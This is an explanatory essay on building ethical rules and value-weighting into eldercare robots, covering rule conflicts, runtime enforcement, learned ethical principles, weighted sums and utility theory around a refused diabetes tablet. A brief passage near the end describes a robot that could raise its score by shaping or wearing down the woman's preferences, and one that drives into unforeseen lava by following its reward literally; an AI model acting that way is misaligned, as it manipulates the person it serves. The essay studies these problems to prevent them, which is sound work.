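| Rules that clash in some situations | The robot must message the nurse about a third missed dose, and must not message her while she is with another patient. |
| A redundant rule | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes, but other rules already make it do so within 20. |
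| Rules so strict that the robot cannot do its job | The robot should stay with someone who has fallen, but other rules send it away. |
| A gap | The robot can obey every rule and still do something harmful. |

The fault in the rules about falls is hard to spot by reading them, because each rule looks harmless on its own. One requires the robot to call for support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the person within 15 minutes of that call. Together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but the designers wanted it to stay for at least 30.

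Exceptions can leave gaps in the rules. For example, a rule might require the robot to open the curtains on request unless the person is underdressed. The exception removes the duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening them, so the robot could expose the person to the street without breaking any rule. The earlier version avoids this because its exception requires the robot to keep the curtains closed.

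A single clause can also be dead. Suppose somebody adds "unless the sensor has recorded the dose" to the tablet rule. The rule applies only when the sensor has no record, so the clause can never take effect. De Sanctis and colleagues use tools that detect such dead parts. Any round of checking should start with conflicts. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the checks for gaps and excessive strictness leave out situations in which the rules conflict, so they may miss a problem there.

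Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine case studies with 233 rules. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers and engineers found 62 issues, about one for every four rules, even though the people who wrote the rules had thought hard about them.

Formal verification, the general name for such proofs, is stronger than testing because it covers every sequence of events that the formulas can describe. A solver can prove that a set of rules, as written, has no conflicts. Other tools compare the rules with a model of the robot's design and can prove that the model never breaks them. But the proofs depend on what people have put in. A solver treats "open the door" and "close the door" as unrelated until someone states that the robot cannot do both, as De Sanctis and colleagues had to do. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper on the software that runs these checks, rules are insufficient if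 a robot can follow them and still do something undesirable. Somebody must first describe the undesirable thing, so the check cannot find a harm that nobody thought of. The proofs also assume that the robot detects conditions correctly. If the sensor by the bottle misses a dose, the robot will apply the wrong clause, even if the rules have been proved free of conflicts.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

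All this happens before the robot enters the home. De Sanctis and colleagues' system, SLEEC@run.time, applies the rules while the robot is working. It is a separate layer of software beside the robot's own, and it works in a loop:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into the conditions that the rules use. A temperature of 26 °C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
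2. When a condition changes, an enforcer passes it to a server that holds the rules in executable form and evaluates them all.
3. The server returns any obligations that follow, such as "alert the nurse", together with a delay or deadline if there is one.
4. An executor turns each obligation into tasks, and the robot's own software carries these out ahead of whatever it had planned.

A technician can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software, even while the robot is running. If the nurse decides that two evenings without a tablet are enough to worry about, the technician can upload the new rule that afternoon. De Sanctis and colleagues also require the robot to reach a stable state before it switches tasks, which would be important if an obligation came up while the robot was halfway through helping someone into a cardigan.

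De Sanctis and colleagues call a situation "ethics-respectful" when no rule applies in it, assuming that the rules are complete. If the rules may be incomplete, the enforcer cannot distinguish an acceptable situation from one that nobody wrote a rule for. The researchers recognise this and list incomplete rules among the ways a system can end up behaving unacceptably.

They first evaluated the nine rules by interviewing four academic experts, who found the rules generally clear and correct and proposed improvements. One expert's comments led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. All four experts worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods, and the researchers chose them partly for convenience. No nurse or patient was interviewed, so the rules have not faced the kind of questioning that Zhong and Schmiedel carried out in the Swiss home.

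The researchers then ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the system produced the expected obligation in every case. After conditions changed, the obligation took 76.1 milliseconds on average to reach the robot, and never more than 104. To see how the delay grows, they generated 110 artificial sets of between 10 and 60 rules, with up to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 5,500 further tests. The server's time rose roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. The sets had up to 1,200 clauses, and the server took less than 300 milliseconds for about half of them. The nine care rules have only 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to keep such rules out of care homes.

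The tests used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in place of a care robot, and a separate workstation evaluated the rules. A test program supplied conditions such as "the user has physical issues" directly, so the robot did not have to perceive anything. The 76 milliseconds therefore do not include the time needed to recognise that a person is in pain, and the tests could not show whether a robot would recognise it at all. The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet handle time limits such as the minute's rest.

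The expected answers came from the same rules that the system was enforcing, so the 750 correct results show that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good. For example, under the rule for starting a training session, if a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. In the published table, however, a further exception has the robot do nothing if it has not asked for permission. Read literally, this means that the robot will ask only if it has already asked. This may be a slip in the table, since the researchers' description of the rule has the robot asking. But if the slip were in the rules that the system enforced, a robot that said nothing would pass the test. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which set out the logic that SLEEC@run.time uses, warns that an ethical review of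 the whole system remains essential.

### When obedience is the mistake

A robot can also do harm by following a good rule in a situation the rule's writers did not foresee. Suppose one evening the woman is sweating, shaky and more confused than usual, and she pushes the tablet away. Her blood sugar may already be too low, and the tablet could lower it further. A carer would stop offering the tablet, check her blood sugar or give her something sweet, and phone for help. Under the invented rule, the robot asks whether anything is wrong, waits half an hour and offers her the tablet again.

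Designers should add an exception for signs of low blood sugar. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues set out a process for adding such exceptions, in which the rule goes through another round whenever a new concern comes up. They accept that nobody can know that the list of exceptions is complete, and they quote Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for every conceivable circumstance. They advise stopping when another round would no longer make anyone more confident in the rule.

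That is a sensible way to decide when to stop writing, but exceptions also cause problems. Each one may block another, as happened with the third evening, and a nurse can't quickly check a rule with fifteen of them. The robot also has to be able to detect the condition for each exception, so a clause about sweating does nothing if the camera cannot see sweat.

Vague conditions are also a problem, because software needs a threshold for when a woman is "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose expressing the rules in fuzzy logic, where a condition can be true to a degree, say 0.7, rather than only true or false. This would avoid a sudden change in the robot's behaviour when the woman becomes slightly more upset. But someone would still have to decide how much distress outweighs a given loss of privacy.

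Another reply is that the robot should ask a person. Townsend and colleagues (2025) leave the weighing of conflicting values to people such as nurses and carers, while the robot recognises the situation and carries out what they have decided. This is right for the hardest cases, if somebody is available. It does not help the woman with low blood sugar, because the robot calls for help only in the situations its rules list. A rule to call someone whenever no other rule fits would not help her either, since the tablet rule does fit. She needs a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on the robot's understanding of the situation, such as a button on her wrist, though this works only if she is clear-headed enough to press it.

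A learned policy might handle some unlisted situations better than written rules do. Other researchers keep explicit principles but have software derive them from cases that ethicists have judged. This approach requires a way of weighing one duty against another.

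## Scoring and weighting values

The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the engineer Vincent Berenz built an eldercare robot that weighs its duties by a principle learned from cases. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes a simulated version and a physical one, a small humanoid called Nao.

Its duties are *prima facie* duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that people could then rationalise doing whatever they liked. They wanted a procedure that settles conflicts as ethicists would.

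### How the robot ranks its actions

The robot has six possible actions. It can charge its battery, remind someone about a medicine and bring it, engage a person who has been still for too long, warn a person that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a new task. Its software scores each action on seven duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect autonomy, and prevent long immobility.

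*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives each action's scores when a patient has refused a medicine after a reminder and the robot's battery is full. Every action scores 0 for interaction and immobility. The other scores are below, with the robot's first choice at the top.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
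|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning, seeking a task and charging would tie at −1 if the robot added the scores. Instead, it compares actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum, for every duty, on the first action's score minus the second's. The first action ranks above the second if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

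Warning the patient ranks above seeking a task under a clause that requires the higher-ranked action to be at least one step better on avoiding harm. The clause allows that action to be up to two steps worse on doing good and one step worse on commitments, and it sets no effective limit on lost autonomy. Warning ranks above notifying the overseer because the two differ only on autonomy, which a warning violates less. The robot therefore warns the patient, and notifies the overseer if the warning has no effect.

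A decision tree, a branching series of questions, computes the scores from ten yes-or-no facts, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". The software derived the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. The scores change with the facts. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) gives an example in which reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot reminds. After the refusal in the table above, reminding ranks last.

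The robot would handle the 82-year-old woman's refusal badly. The ten facts don't include which medicine she refused, why, or whether she says she has already taken it, and none of the seven duties concerns privacy. If she had already taken the medicine and the robot warned her that it would tell someone, she might take a second tablet to stop it.

### Learning a principle from agreed cases

The Andersons' program GenEth learns such principles by *inductive logic programming*, a technique for deriving logical rules from examples. Each case consists of two actions, their scores and a consensus of ethicists on which is better (Anderson and Anderson, *GenEth*, 2014). For every duty, the program subtracts the worse action's score from the better one's. It also reverses each case to get an example of a wrong verdict. At first the principle's minimums for these differences are so low that any action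 beats any other. The program raises them until no wrong verdict satisfies the principle. If a right verdict then fails as well, the program adds another clause to cover that verdict.

Three cases show how this works for a robot deciding whether to notify an overseer when someone refuses a medicine. Each number is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, and the third case is invented.

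| If the person goes without the medicine | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to some harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| She is slightly less comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Do not notify |
| She loses a great benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

After the first case, one loose clause is enough: an action wins if it is no more than one step worse on avoiding harm. The second case contradicts this, because notifying is no worse on harm there but the ethicists prefer silence. The program has to tighten the clause on harm and add one that takes account of autonomy. The third case adds a clause on benefit. The robot should then notify if doing so is

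- at least one step better on avoiding harm, or
- at least three steps better on benefit, or
- no more than one step worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy.

Anderson and Anderson publish the same principle for medication reminding in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. Under it, the robot's decision depends heavily on one score. If the nurse judges that missing a single diabetes tablet would do some harm, the first clause applies and the robot notifies, however strongly the woman objects. If the nurse judges that it would do no harm and only slightly reduce her comfort, the robot stays silent.

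Learning from cases can also expose a missing value. If two cases have identical scores but an ethicist judges them differently, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a duty or widen a scale. Suppose two refusals are identical except that in one the overseer is the woman's daughter. An ethicist who judges them differently has a reason to add a duty of privacy.

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with 28 questions from four fields, including medication reminding. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. At least three of the five agreed with it on every question. However, about 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. That is a respectable result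 for principles on paper, but no patients or nurses took part, and the test came before the eldercare robot's ten clauses.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) criticise the reliance on ethicists' intuitions, arguing that these are inconsistent and not much better than other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect because, as they acknowledge, it concerns whether ethicists live by their beliefs. Their objection about missing consensus is stronger. The Andersons hold that a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, but Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice. When the woman refuses, a robot standing beside her has to do something next, even if it only goes back to its charger.

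### Adding up weighted scores

A *weighted sum* is a simpler way to combine scores. For each option *a*, the designer multiplies its score on each value by a weight for that value and adds the results:

U(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is the option's score on the first value and w₁ is that value's weight. The weights usually add up to 1, and the robot picks the option with the highest total. For the refused tablet, with invented scores from −2 to +2:

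| Option | Health | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal and log it | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Remind her again | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Call the nurse | +2 | −2 | −1 |

Suppose the woman's answers to the designer's questions give weights of 0.5 for health, 0.4 for autonomy and 0.1 for privacy. Accepting her refusal then scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3. Reminding her again scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and calling the nurse scores 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the robot accepts. If the nurse's answers give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, accepting scores 0, reminding 0.3 and calling 0.5, so the robot calls the nurse. Shifting 0.1 of the weight from autonomy to health changes the robot's choice from accepting to calling, and at no point in between would it choose to remind her again.

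No other split of the remaining weight would help, as long as privacy stays at 0.1. Let *h* be the weight on health, so that autonomy gets 0.9 − *h*. The totals are:

- accept: −*h* + 2(0.9 − *h*) = 1.8 − 3*h*
- remind again: *h* − (0.9 − *h*) = 2*h* − 0.9
- call the nurse: 2*h* − 2(0.9 − *h*) − 0.1 = 4*h* − 1.9

Reminding scores higher than accepting her refusal only if *h* is above 0.54, and higher than calling the nurse only if *h* is below 0.5. *h* can't be both, so the robot never reminds her. It accepts her refusal if *h* is below about 0.53 and calls the nurse if it is higher.

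A weighted sum can reject a compromise like reminding because it depends only on the rate of exchange between values. Moving from accepting to reminding gains two steps of health and loses three of autonomy, or one and a half steps of autonomy for each step of health. Moving from reminding to calling the nurse gains one more step of health and loses one of autonomy and one of privacy. Because privacy has little weight here, the second move gives up less for each step of health, so any weights that justify the first move also justify the second. Reminding could win if privacy had more than a sixth of the total weight, because the loss of privacy would then count more against calling the nurse.

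Many people would choose the second reminder anyway. In the ACCOMPANY focus groups, older people looked for compromises, and the invented rule for the refused tablet also has the robot ask again. People who prefer this middle option may feel that one severe violation is worse than two mild ones, which a plain sum doesn't capture unless the scores already reflect it.

### Asking people for weights

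How important health is to the woman depends on how much of it is at stake, so asking her about its importance in general would not produce a useful weight. The designer can instead use *swing weighting*, a technique from decision analysis. The designer describes an imaginary evening on which all three values are at −2 and asks which one she would most like to raise to +2. She chooses health, which gets 100 points. She then says how much the other two improvements are worth by comparison, perhaps 80 points for autonomy and 20 for privacy. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

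These weights depend on how −2 and +2 are described. If −2 for health means a night in hospital, the person assigning points will give the improvement from −2 to +2 more points than if −2 means a slightly high blood sugar reading. A weight is therefore the value of a step on a particular scale, and its meaning changes if a designer reuses it with a differently worded scale.

The designer can also infer the weights from the woman's choices. She compares pairs of imagined evenings, and software looks for weights that reproduce her preferences. This checks the method as well as the weights. If she picks the second reminder whenever it is offered, and treats privacy as a minor matter, no set of weights will fit her answers, so the designer knows that something is wrong with the scores or with adding them.

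When several people supply weights, someone must also choose how to combine them. According to a BMJ blog post, the book *Moral AI* by Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer proposes surveying people's moral views, eliciting weights, correcting for bias that comes from ignorance, and combining individual preferences into a group judgement. Averaging, the obvious method, can leave a person's view with no effect on the decision. Averaging the woman's weights with the nurse's gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1. The totals are then 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, so the robot calls the nurse, as it would have if nobody had asked the woman.

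Discussion may work better with so few people. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues describe a process in which participants name the values that each option promotes or harms and explain their reasons to one another. They then rank the options again and discuss any differences. The woman and the nurse might still disagree, but they would understand each other's reasons.

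### Which scores can be added

Labels such as "some" and "much" form an *ordinal* scale. Like first, second and third place in a race, they rank outcomes without measuring the gaps between them. To use a weighted sum, a designer needs an *interval* scale, on which equal steps mean equal differences, as on a Celsius thermometer.

The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose the woman minds a severe violation of her autonomy four times as much as a mild one instead of twice as much. The designer replaces −2 with −4, which keeps the labels in the same order. With the nurse's weights, calling the nurse now scores 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.1, and reminding again has the highest score, 0.3. To find out which spacing is right, the designer has to ask her whether going from a mild violation to a severe one is as bad as going from none to a mild one.

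The zero point matters less, because adding 3 to every option's health score raises all the totals by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But doubling every health score can change the ranking unless the designer also halves the weight. The Andersons' learned principle does not add scores across duties, but it subtracts them within each duty, so it also relies on the steps between scores being even.

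A sum has a further requirement, which is that a step on one value is worth the same whatever happens on the others. The Andersons' first ethics program was a plain sum. It multiplied each person's expected pleasure by its likelihood and added the results, and they abandoned the approach because it could justify sacrificing one person for several. Later they found that weighting several duties does not work either. Two of the cases they use, about patients who refuse treatment, show why:

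- A patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and some harm will follow. The doctor should try again. On avoiding harm, trying again scores +1 and accepting −1, a gain of two steps. On autonomy, trying again scores −1 and accepting +1, a loss of two. Harm must therefore weigh more than autonomy.
- A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept this. Trying again would gain four steps on harm and lose three on autonomy, so harm must weigh less than three quarters as much as autonomy.

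No single pair of weights meets both conditions. The ethicists hold that harm should stop counting against a refusal once the refusal is fully autonomous, and a fixed weight can't express that. The care robot's designer has the same problem with a woman who is lucid at breakfast and confused at night. Separate weights for the two states would help if the robot could tell which state she was in.

### Strict priority and hard constraints

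Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the values and the robot compares options on the first value alone. It uses the second value only to break a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Robots often work in a similar way by default. Dignum and colleagues point out that programmers may list a robot's plans in a file in order of priority.

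In the case of the refused tablet, the robot calls the nurse if health ranks first and accepts the refusal if autonomy ranks first. If privacy ranks first, accepting the refusal and reminding the person again are tied, and the next value decides. Of the six possible orders, only privacy, health, autonomy leads to a second reminder.

Strict priority avoids arguments about exact weights, but it gives extreme results. If a resident refused a vitamin, a robot that put health first would call the nurse if that helped the resident's health at all, while one that put autonomy first would accept even a refusal that was likely to kill her. The result also depends on how finely the designer scores, because lower values matter only when higher ones tie. Ties are common on a five-step scale and would be very rare on a hundred-step scale.

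A weighted sum can rank options exactly as strict priority would. On three five-point scales, weights of 25, 5 and 1 do this, because the largest possible gain on the two lower values together is 5 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 24, less than the 25 for one point on the first. A designer who picks very unequal weights may therefore set a strict priority without meaning to.

Strict priority is safer for breaking ties than for making the main decision. The simulated medicine-reminding robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) puts the resident's commands first when its ethical software suggests more than one action. After three follow-ups, it considers following up again, recording the refusal or reporting it. The resident's command can only decide which of the acceptable actions the robot takes.

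A hard constraint, such as the ban on a second dose in one evening, removes options before the robot scores them. It doesn't affect the choice among the remaining options, whereas a value ranked first does. A robot that ranks safety first will always prefer the slightly safer option, so it might never let the woman carry her own tea. If safety is a constraint instead, the robot rules out the dangerous options and then considers what she wants.

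Constraints can also lead the robot to choose a compromise it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose the group agrees that the robot may not call the nurse against the woman's wishes unless she is in danger of serious harm. On an ordinary evening, the only options left are accepting and reminding. With the nurse's weights, these score 0 and 0.3, so the robot reminds her again.

Like written rules, constraints can clash and leave the robot with no options, so the designer must decide in advance which one takes priority. Equipment can enforce some constraints in place of the robot's software. Dignum and colleagues describe regulating the environment so that a robot never faces a moral dilemma. For the tablet, a locked dispenser could release one dose per evening.

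### Testing how much a choice depends on its weights

Before anyone relies on a weighted sum, the designer should find out how easily its choice changes. This *sensitivity analysis* needs only a spreadsheet:

1. **Write down the options, scores and starting weights, and calculate the totals.** With the woman's weights, accepting wins by 0.2.
2. **Move one weight at a time through its whole range.** With privacy at 0.1, the choice changes when the weight on health goes from 0.5 to about 0.53. If the weight on privacy changes instead, while health and autonomy stay in the ratio 5 to 4, accepting always wins. The group need not spend an afternoon arguing about privacy unless it also changes that ratio.
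3. **Change each score by one step.** With the woman's weights, a one-step change in any of five of the nine scores is enough to stop accepting from winning.
4. **Change the spacing of the scales.** Counting a severe violation of autonomy as −4 makes no difference with the woman's weights, but with the nurse's it turns a call into a second reminder.
5. **Repeat the calculation with the weights of everyone who has a say.** Here the woman and the nurse get different answers.
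6. **Sort the situations.** The robot can decide those in which the same option wins throughout. Where the choice changes, the people involved should settle the matter beforehand, and the designer should write their decision as a rule.

People often argue about the weights when the scores matter more. In the example, reminding the woman again scores −1 for autonomy because it goes against what she has just said. But over breakfast she asked the robot not to take her first no too seriously. Hooker and Kim argue that interfering with someone does not violate her autonomy if she has given informed consent to it. If her nurse and doctor accept that her request was informed consent, a second reminder scores 0 for autonomy. Its total becomes 0.5 with the woman's weights and 0.6 with the nurse's, and the robot reminds her again either way.

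## Deciding whether to trust a utility function

A designer can use a sensitivity analysis to measure how easily the robot's choice changes with the weights, but doing so still assumes that the robot should act on one number per outcome. Decision researchers disagree about whether it should. A robot that treats its utility function as complete and correct will go ahead in cases where a robot that treats the function as somebody's best guess would stop and check.

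### The case for numbers

A robot that does nothing after a refusal has still made a choice, as Hooker and Kim pointed out, so it makes trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down. If a trade-off is written as a number in a file, the nurse can read it, object to it and get it changed. Public bodies already put numbers on trade-offs. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which puts a value on a statistical life, and Britain's National Health Service, which counts the years of life a treatment saves and weights them by quality. He thinks such measures are flawed, but people can at least argue with them.

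Even with a constraint such as "no second dose on the same evening", somebody has to decide how small the chance of a second dose must be. Taken literally, the constraint would stop the robot from ever offering a tablet, since no sensor can completely rule out that the woman has already had one.

The theoretical case for a utility function rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that the theorem matters as much as people think, but they list its four conditions on preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). The options being compared may be gambles, such as a 95 per cent chance of one outcome and a 5 per cent chance of another.

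- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers a reminder to a phone call, and a phone call to silence, also prefers a reminder to silence.
- *Continuity*: preferences change smoothly with probability. If a missed dose is worse than a correct one and better than a double one, some gamble between the correct and the double dose is exactly as good as the missed dose.
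- *Independence*: someone who prefers a call from the nurse to a visit still prefers it if there is a 10 per cent chance that a power cut will prevent either.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they were maximising *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Defenders of the theorem argue that breaking its conditions has bad consequences. Suppose a robot ranks reminding above calling the nurse, calling above silence, and silence above reminding. It could switch from silence to a call, from the call to a reminder, and from the reminder back to silence, disturbing the woman at every step and gaining nothing. Philosophers call this a *money pump* because a trader could charge a small fee for each swap.

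### The case against

The theorem concerns only whether preferences are consistent, whatever they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing can count as maximising some utility function. So a designer who knows only that a robot maximises expected utility knows very little about how it will treat the woman.

They also reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. Some values can't be measured on a common scale, and a person may then have a *preferential gap*, where she prefers neither option but doesn't find them equal. Suppose the woman has to choose between staying in her flat, where she risks lying on the floor all night after a fall, and moving to a care home near her daughter. If she found the two exactly equal, a slightly bigger room would make her choose the care home. It probably wouldn't, so she probably has a gap that no pair of numbers can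 represent.

There is also a money-pump argument against gaps. Because the woman has no preference between the flat and the care home, she might swap the flat for the care home, then swap the care home for the same flat without its evening nurse, which is plainly worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that she only has to refuse any offer worse than something she has already turned down. That rule blocks the second swap without changing her preferences.

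The objection is strongest for large decisions such as moving house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score is reasonable for a narrow task, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade off their values. A reminder to take a vitamin is probably narrow in this sense. A refused diabetes tablet is a harder case because her right to refuse conflicts with her health.

Using different scores for different situations helps, but it creates a new danger. If the robot adds up its scores over many evenings, it can raise its total by steering her towards evenings that score well. For example, it might talk her into giving instructions that are easier to carry out.

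### Eckersley's impossibility argument

Eckersley starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare groups of people of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of possible populations has at least one of six repellent consequences. One is that some vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living counts as better than a very happy one. A ranking that avoided all six would have to be circular, and numerical scores cannot represent a circular ranking.

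Eckersley expects similar clashes between other goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. The robot's circular ranking is a small example. The robot ranks a reminder above calling the nurse for the sake of privacy, calling the nurse above silence for the sake of health, and silence above another reminder for the sake of calm. Each preference sounds reasonable, but no utility function can satisfy all three.

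He considers several replies:

- *The stakes are small.* He answers that small decisions can also break principles people care about, and that people tend not to question decision tools enough.
- *The machine can learn values from people.* If what it learns is still a complete ranking, the clash is still there, because it also runs through the choices that people make when somebody asks them to compare options in pairs.
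- *Better exchange rates between the goods will solve it.* More complicated formulas bring back the same problem in another form.
- *People should accept one of the unwelcome consequences.* He thinks it would be irresponsible to build one in while there is so little agreement about which.

Eckersley proposes making the robot's objective uncertain. The robot may leave some comparisons open, or assign a probability of, say, 70 per cent to one option being better. This does not remove the clash entirely, because any complete ranking breaks at least one of the three principles in the tablet example. The probabilities of breaking each principle therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. He proves that for a circle of *n* steps this minimum is 1/*n*. He suggests that a machine take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by a set margin,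 and otherwise ask for supervision.

The argument is weaker for a robot in a flat than for a government planning for future generations. The robot does not decide who will exist, and nobody has to believe that silence is better than another reminder on every evening. People usually resolve such conflicts by relaxing one of the principles. But Eckersley's recommendation does not depend on the theorems. Doubt about which option is better is common in care, and a robot that cannot represent that doubt has no reason to ask.

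### Missing variables and changing preferences

A utility function scores only what its designer thought to include. Some diabetes tablets can push blood sugar too low if the person has not eaten. If the designer assumed that the person always eats dinner, the function will score a tablet taken on an empty stomach as highly as one taken after a meal. A sensitivity analysis would not reveal the mistake, because it varies only the numbers already in the function.

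Dementia raises a different problem because the woman's preferences may change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning from genuine changes of value. If a person changes her mind because she has learned something, a robot can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. If her values drift, neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed. They do not discuss dementia, where the distinction is hard to apply because some of the woman's evening refusals come from confusion about facts and others may come from a real change in what she cares about. Giving the robot only her breakfast preferences would ignore what she wants at night, but giving it only her current ones would discard a request she made with a clear head.

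The robot may also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, so a system designed to satisfy expressed preferences can succeed by shaping them. If a robot wears the woman down until she says yes every evening, it will score perfectly on satisfying her expressed preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead aim for the standard of a good assistant, which the people affected would agree on. A good assistant admits when it does not know something, including the answer to a hard choice, and respects the values behind a request. The woman's page of values is a modest attempt at such a standard, but it leaves the question of breakfast and evening open, so even with a standard, someone still has to decide.

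### Treating the written function as evidence

A middle position is for the designer to write down a utility function and for the robot to treat it as evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed this idea for reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function leaves out lava because she never thought of it, and the robot drives into it.

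Their method asks which true reward functions would explain what Alice wrote:

P(true function | written function) ∝ P(written function | true function) × P(true function)

The last term is the robot's prior belief. The middle term is high if the written function, *in the settings Alice had in mind*, produces behaviour that scores well on the true function. Her settings had no lava, so a true function that penalises lava explains her choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore be unsure whether the true function penalises lava. Similarly, if every evening the designer had in mind included dinner, the written function is no evidence that a tablet without dinner is fine.

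The researchers tested this in a simulated grid. Alice's setting was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but the robot was tested on maps with 5 per cent lava. In the harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements for each square and no lava detector. A robot that took the reward literally was prone to drive into the lava, while one that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously largely avoided it. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot was likely to meet a lava square that the classifier had labelled as target. The cautious robot had a harder time inferring the true reward, because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the classifier's labels, while the reward functions it considered were weighted sums of the raw measurements.

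These are simple grids with no people in them. The method also needs a prior that includes a utility function close to the true one. If none of the robot's measurements relate to eating, its prior cannot include a utility function that values dinner.

Uncertainty about the utility function does not by itself make the robot careful. If the robot averages the candidate functions, it acts as though the average were its only function. The uncertainty affects what it does only if the robot guards against bad cases or can find out more.

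### Three decision rules for the refused tablet

Suppose the sensor has no record of a dose and the woman refuses. She may have already taken the tablet or forgotten it. The robot can press her until she takes it, leave her alone or ask the nurse. The table uses invented figures. If the nurse answers perfectly, asking scores 0 if the woman has taken the tablet and +4 if she forgot, minus 1 in each case for the disturbance and the loss of privacy.

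| Option | Already taken | Forgotten | Expected utility at 95% "forgotten" | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press her | −10 | +4 | 3.3 | −10 | 10 |
| Leave her | 0 | −2 | −1.9 | −2 | 6 |
| Ask the nurse | −1 | +3 | 2.8 | −1 | 1 |

The 95 per cent could come from the sensor. Suppose that over 200 evenings she took the tablet on 100 and forgot it on 100, and that the sensor fails to record one in 20 of the doses she takes. It will have no record for 105 evenings, and she forgot the tablet on 100 of those, or about 95 per cent.

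Pressing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−10) = 3.3, so the robot presses. If *q* is the probability that she forgot, pressing is worth 14*q* − 10, asking is worth 4*q* − 1, and leaving her alone is worth −2*q*. Asking is better than pressing when *q* is below 0.9, and leaving her alone is best when *q* is below one sixth. The choice therefore depends on the sensor's error rate. If the sensor misses one dose in eight, *q* falls to 0.89 and the robot asks.

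Under **maximin**, the robot ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −10, −2 and −1, so it asks the nurse.

**Minimax regret.** The *regret* of an option is how far it falls short of the best option in the same circumstances. If she has taken the tablet, the best outcome is 0, so pressing has a regret of 10. If she forgot, the best outcome is +4, so leaving her has a regret of 6. The robot picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to ask.

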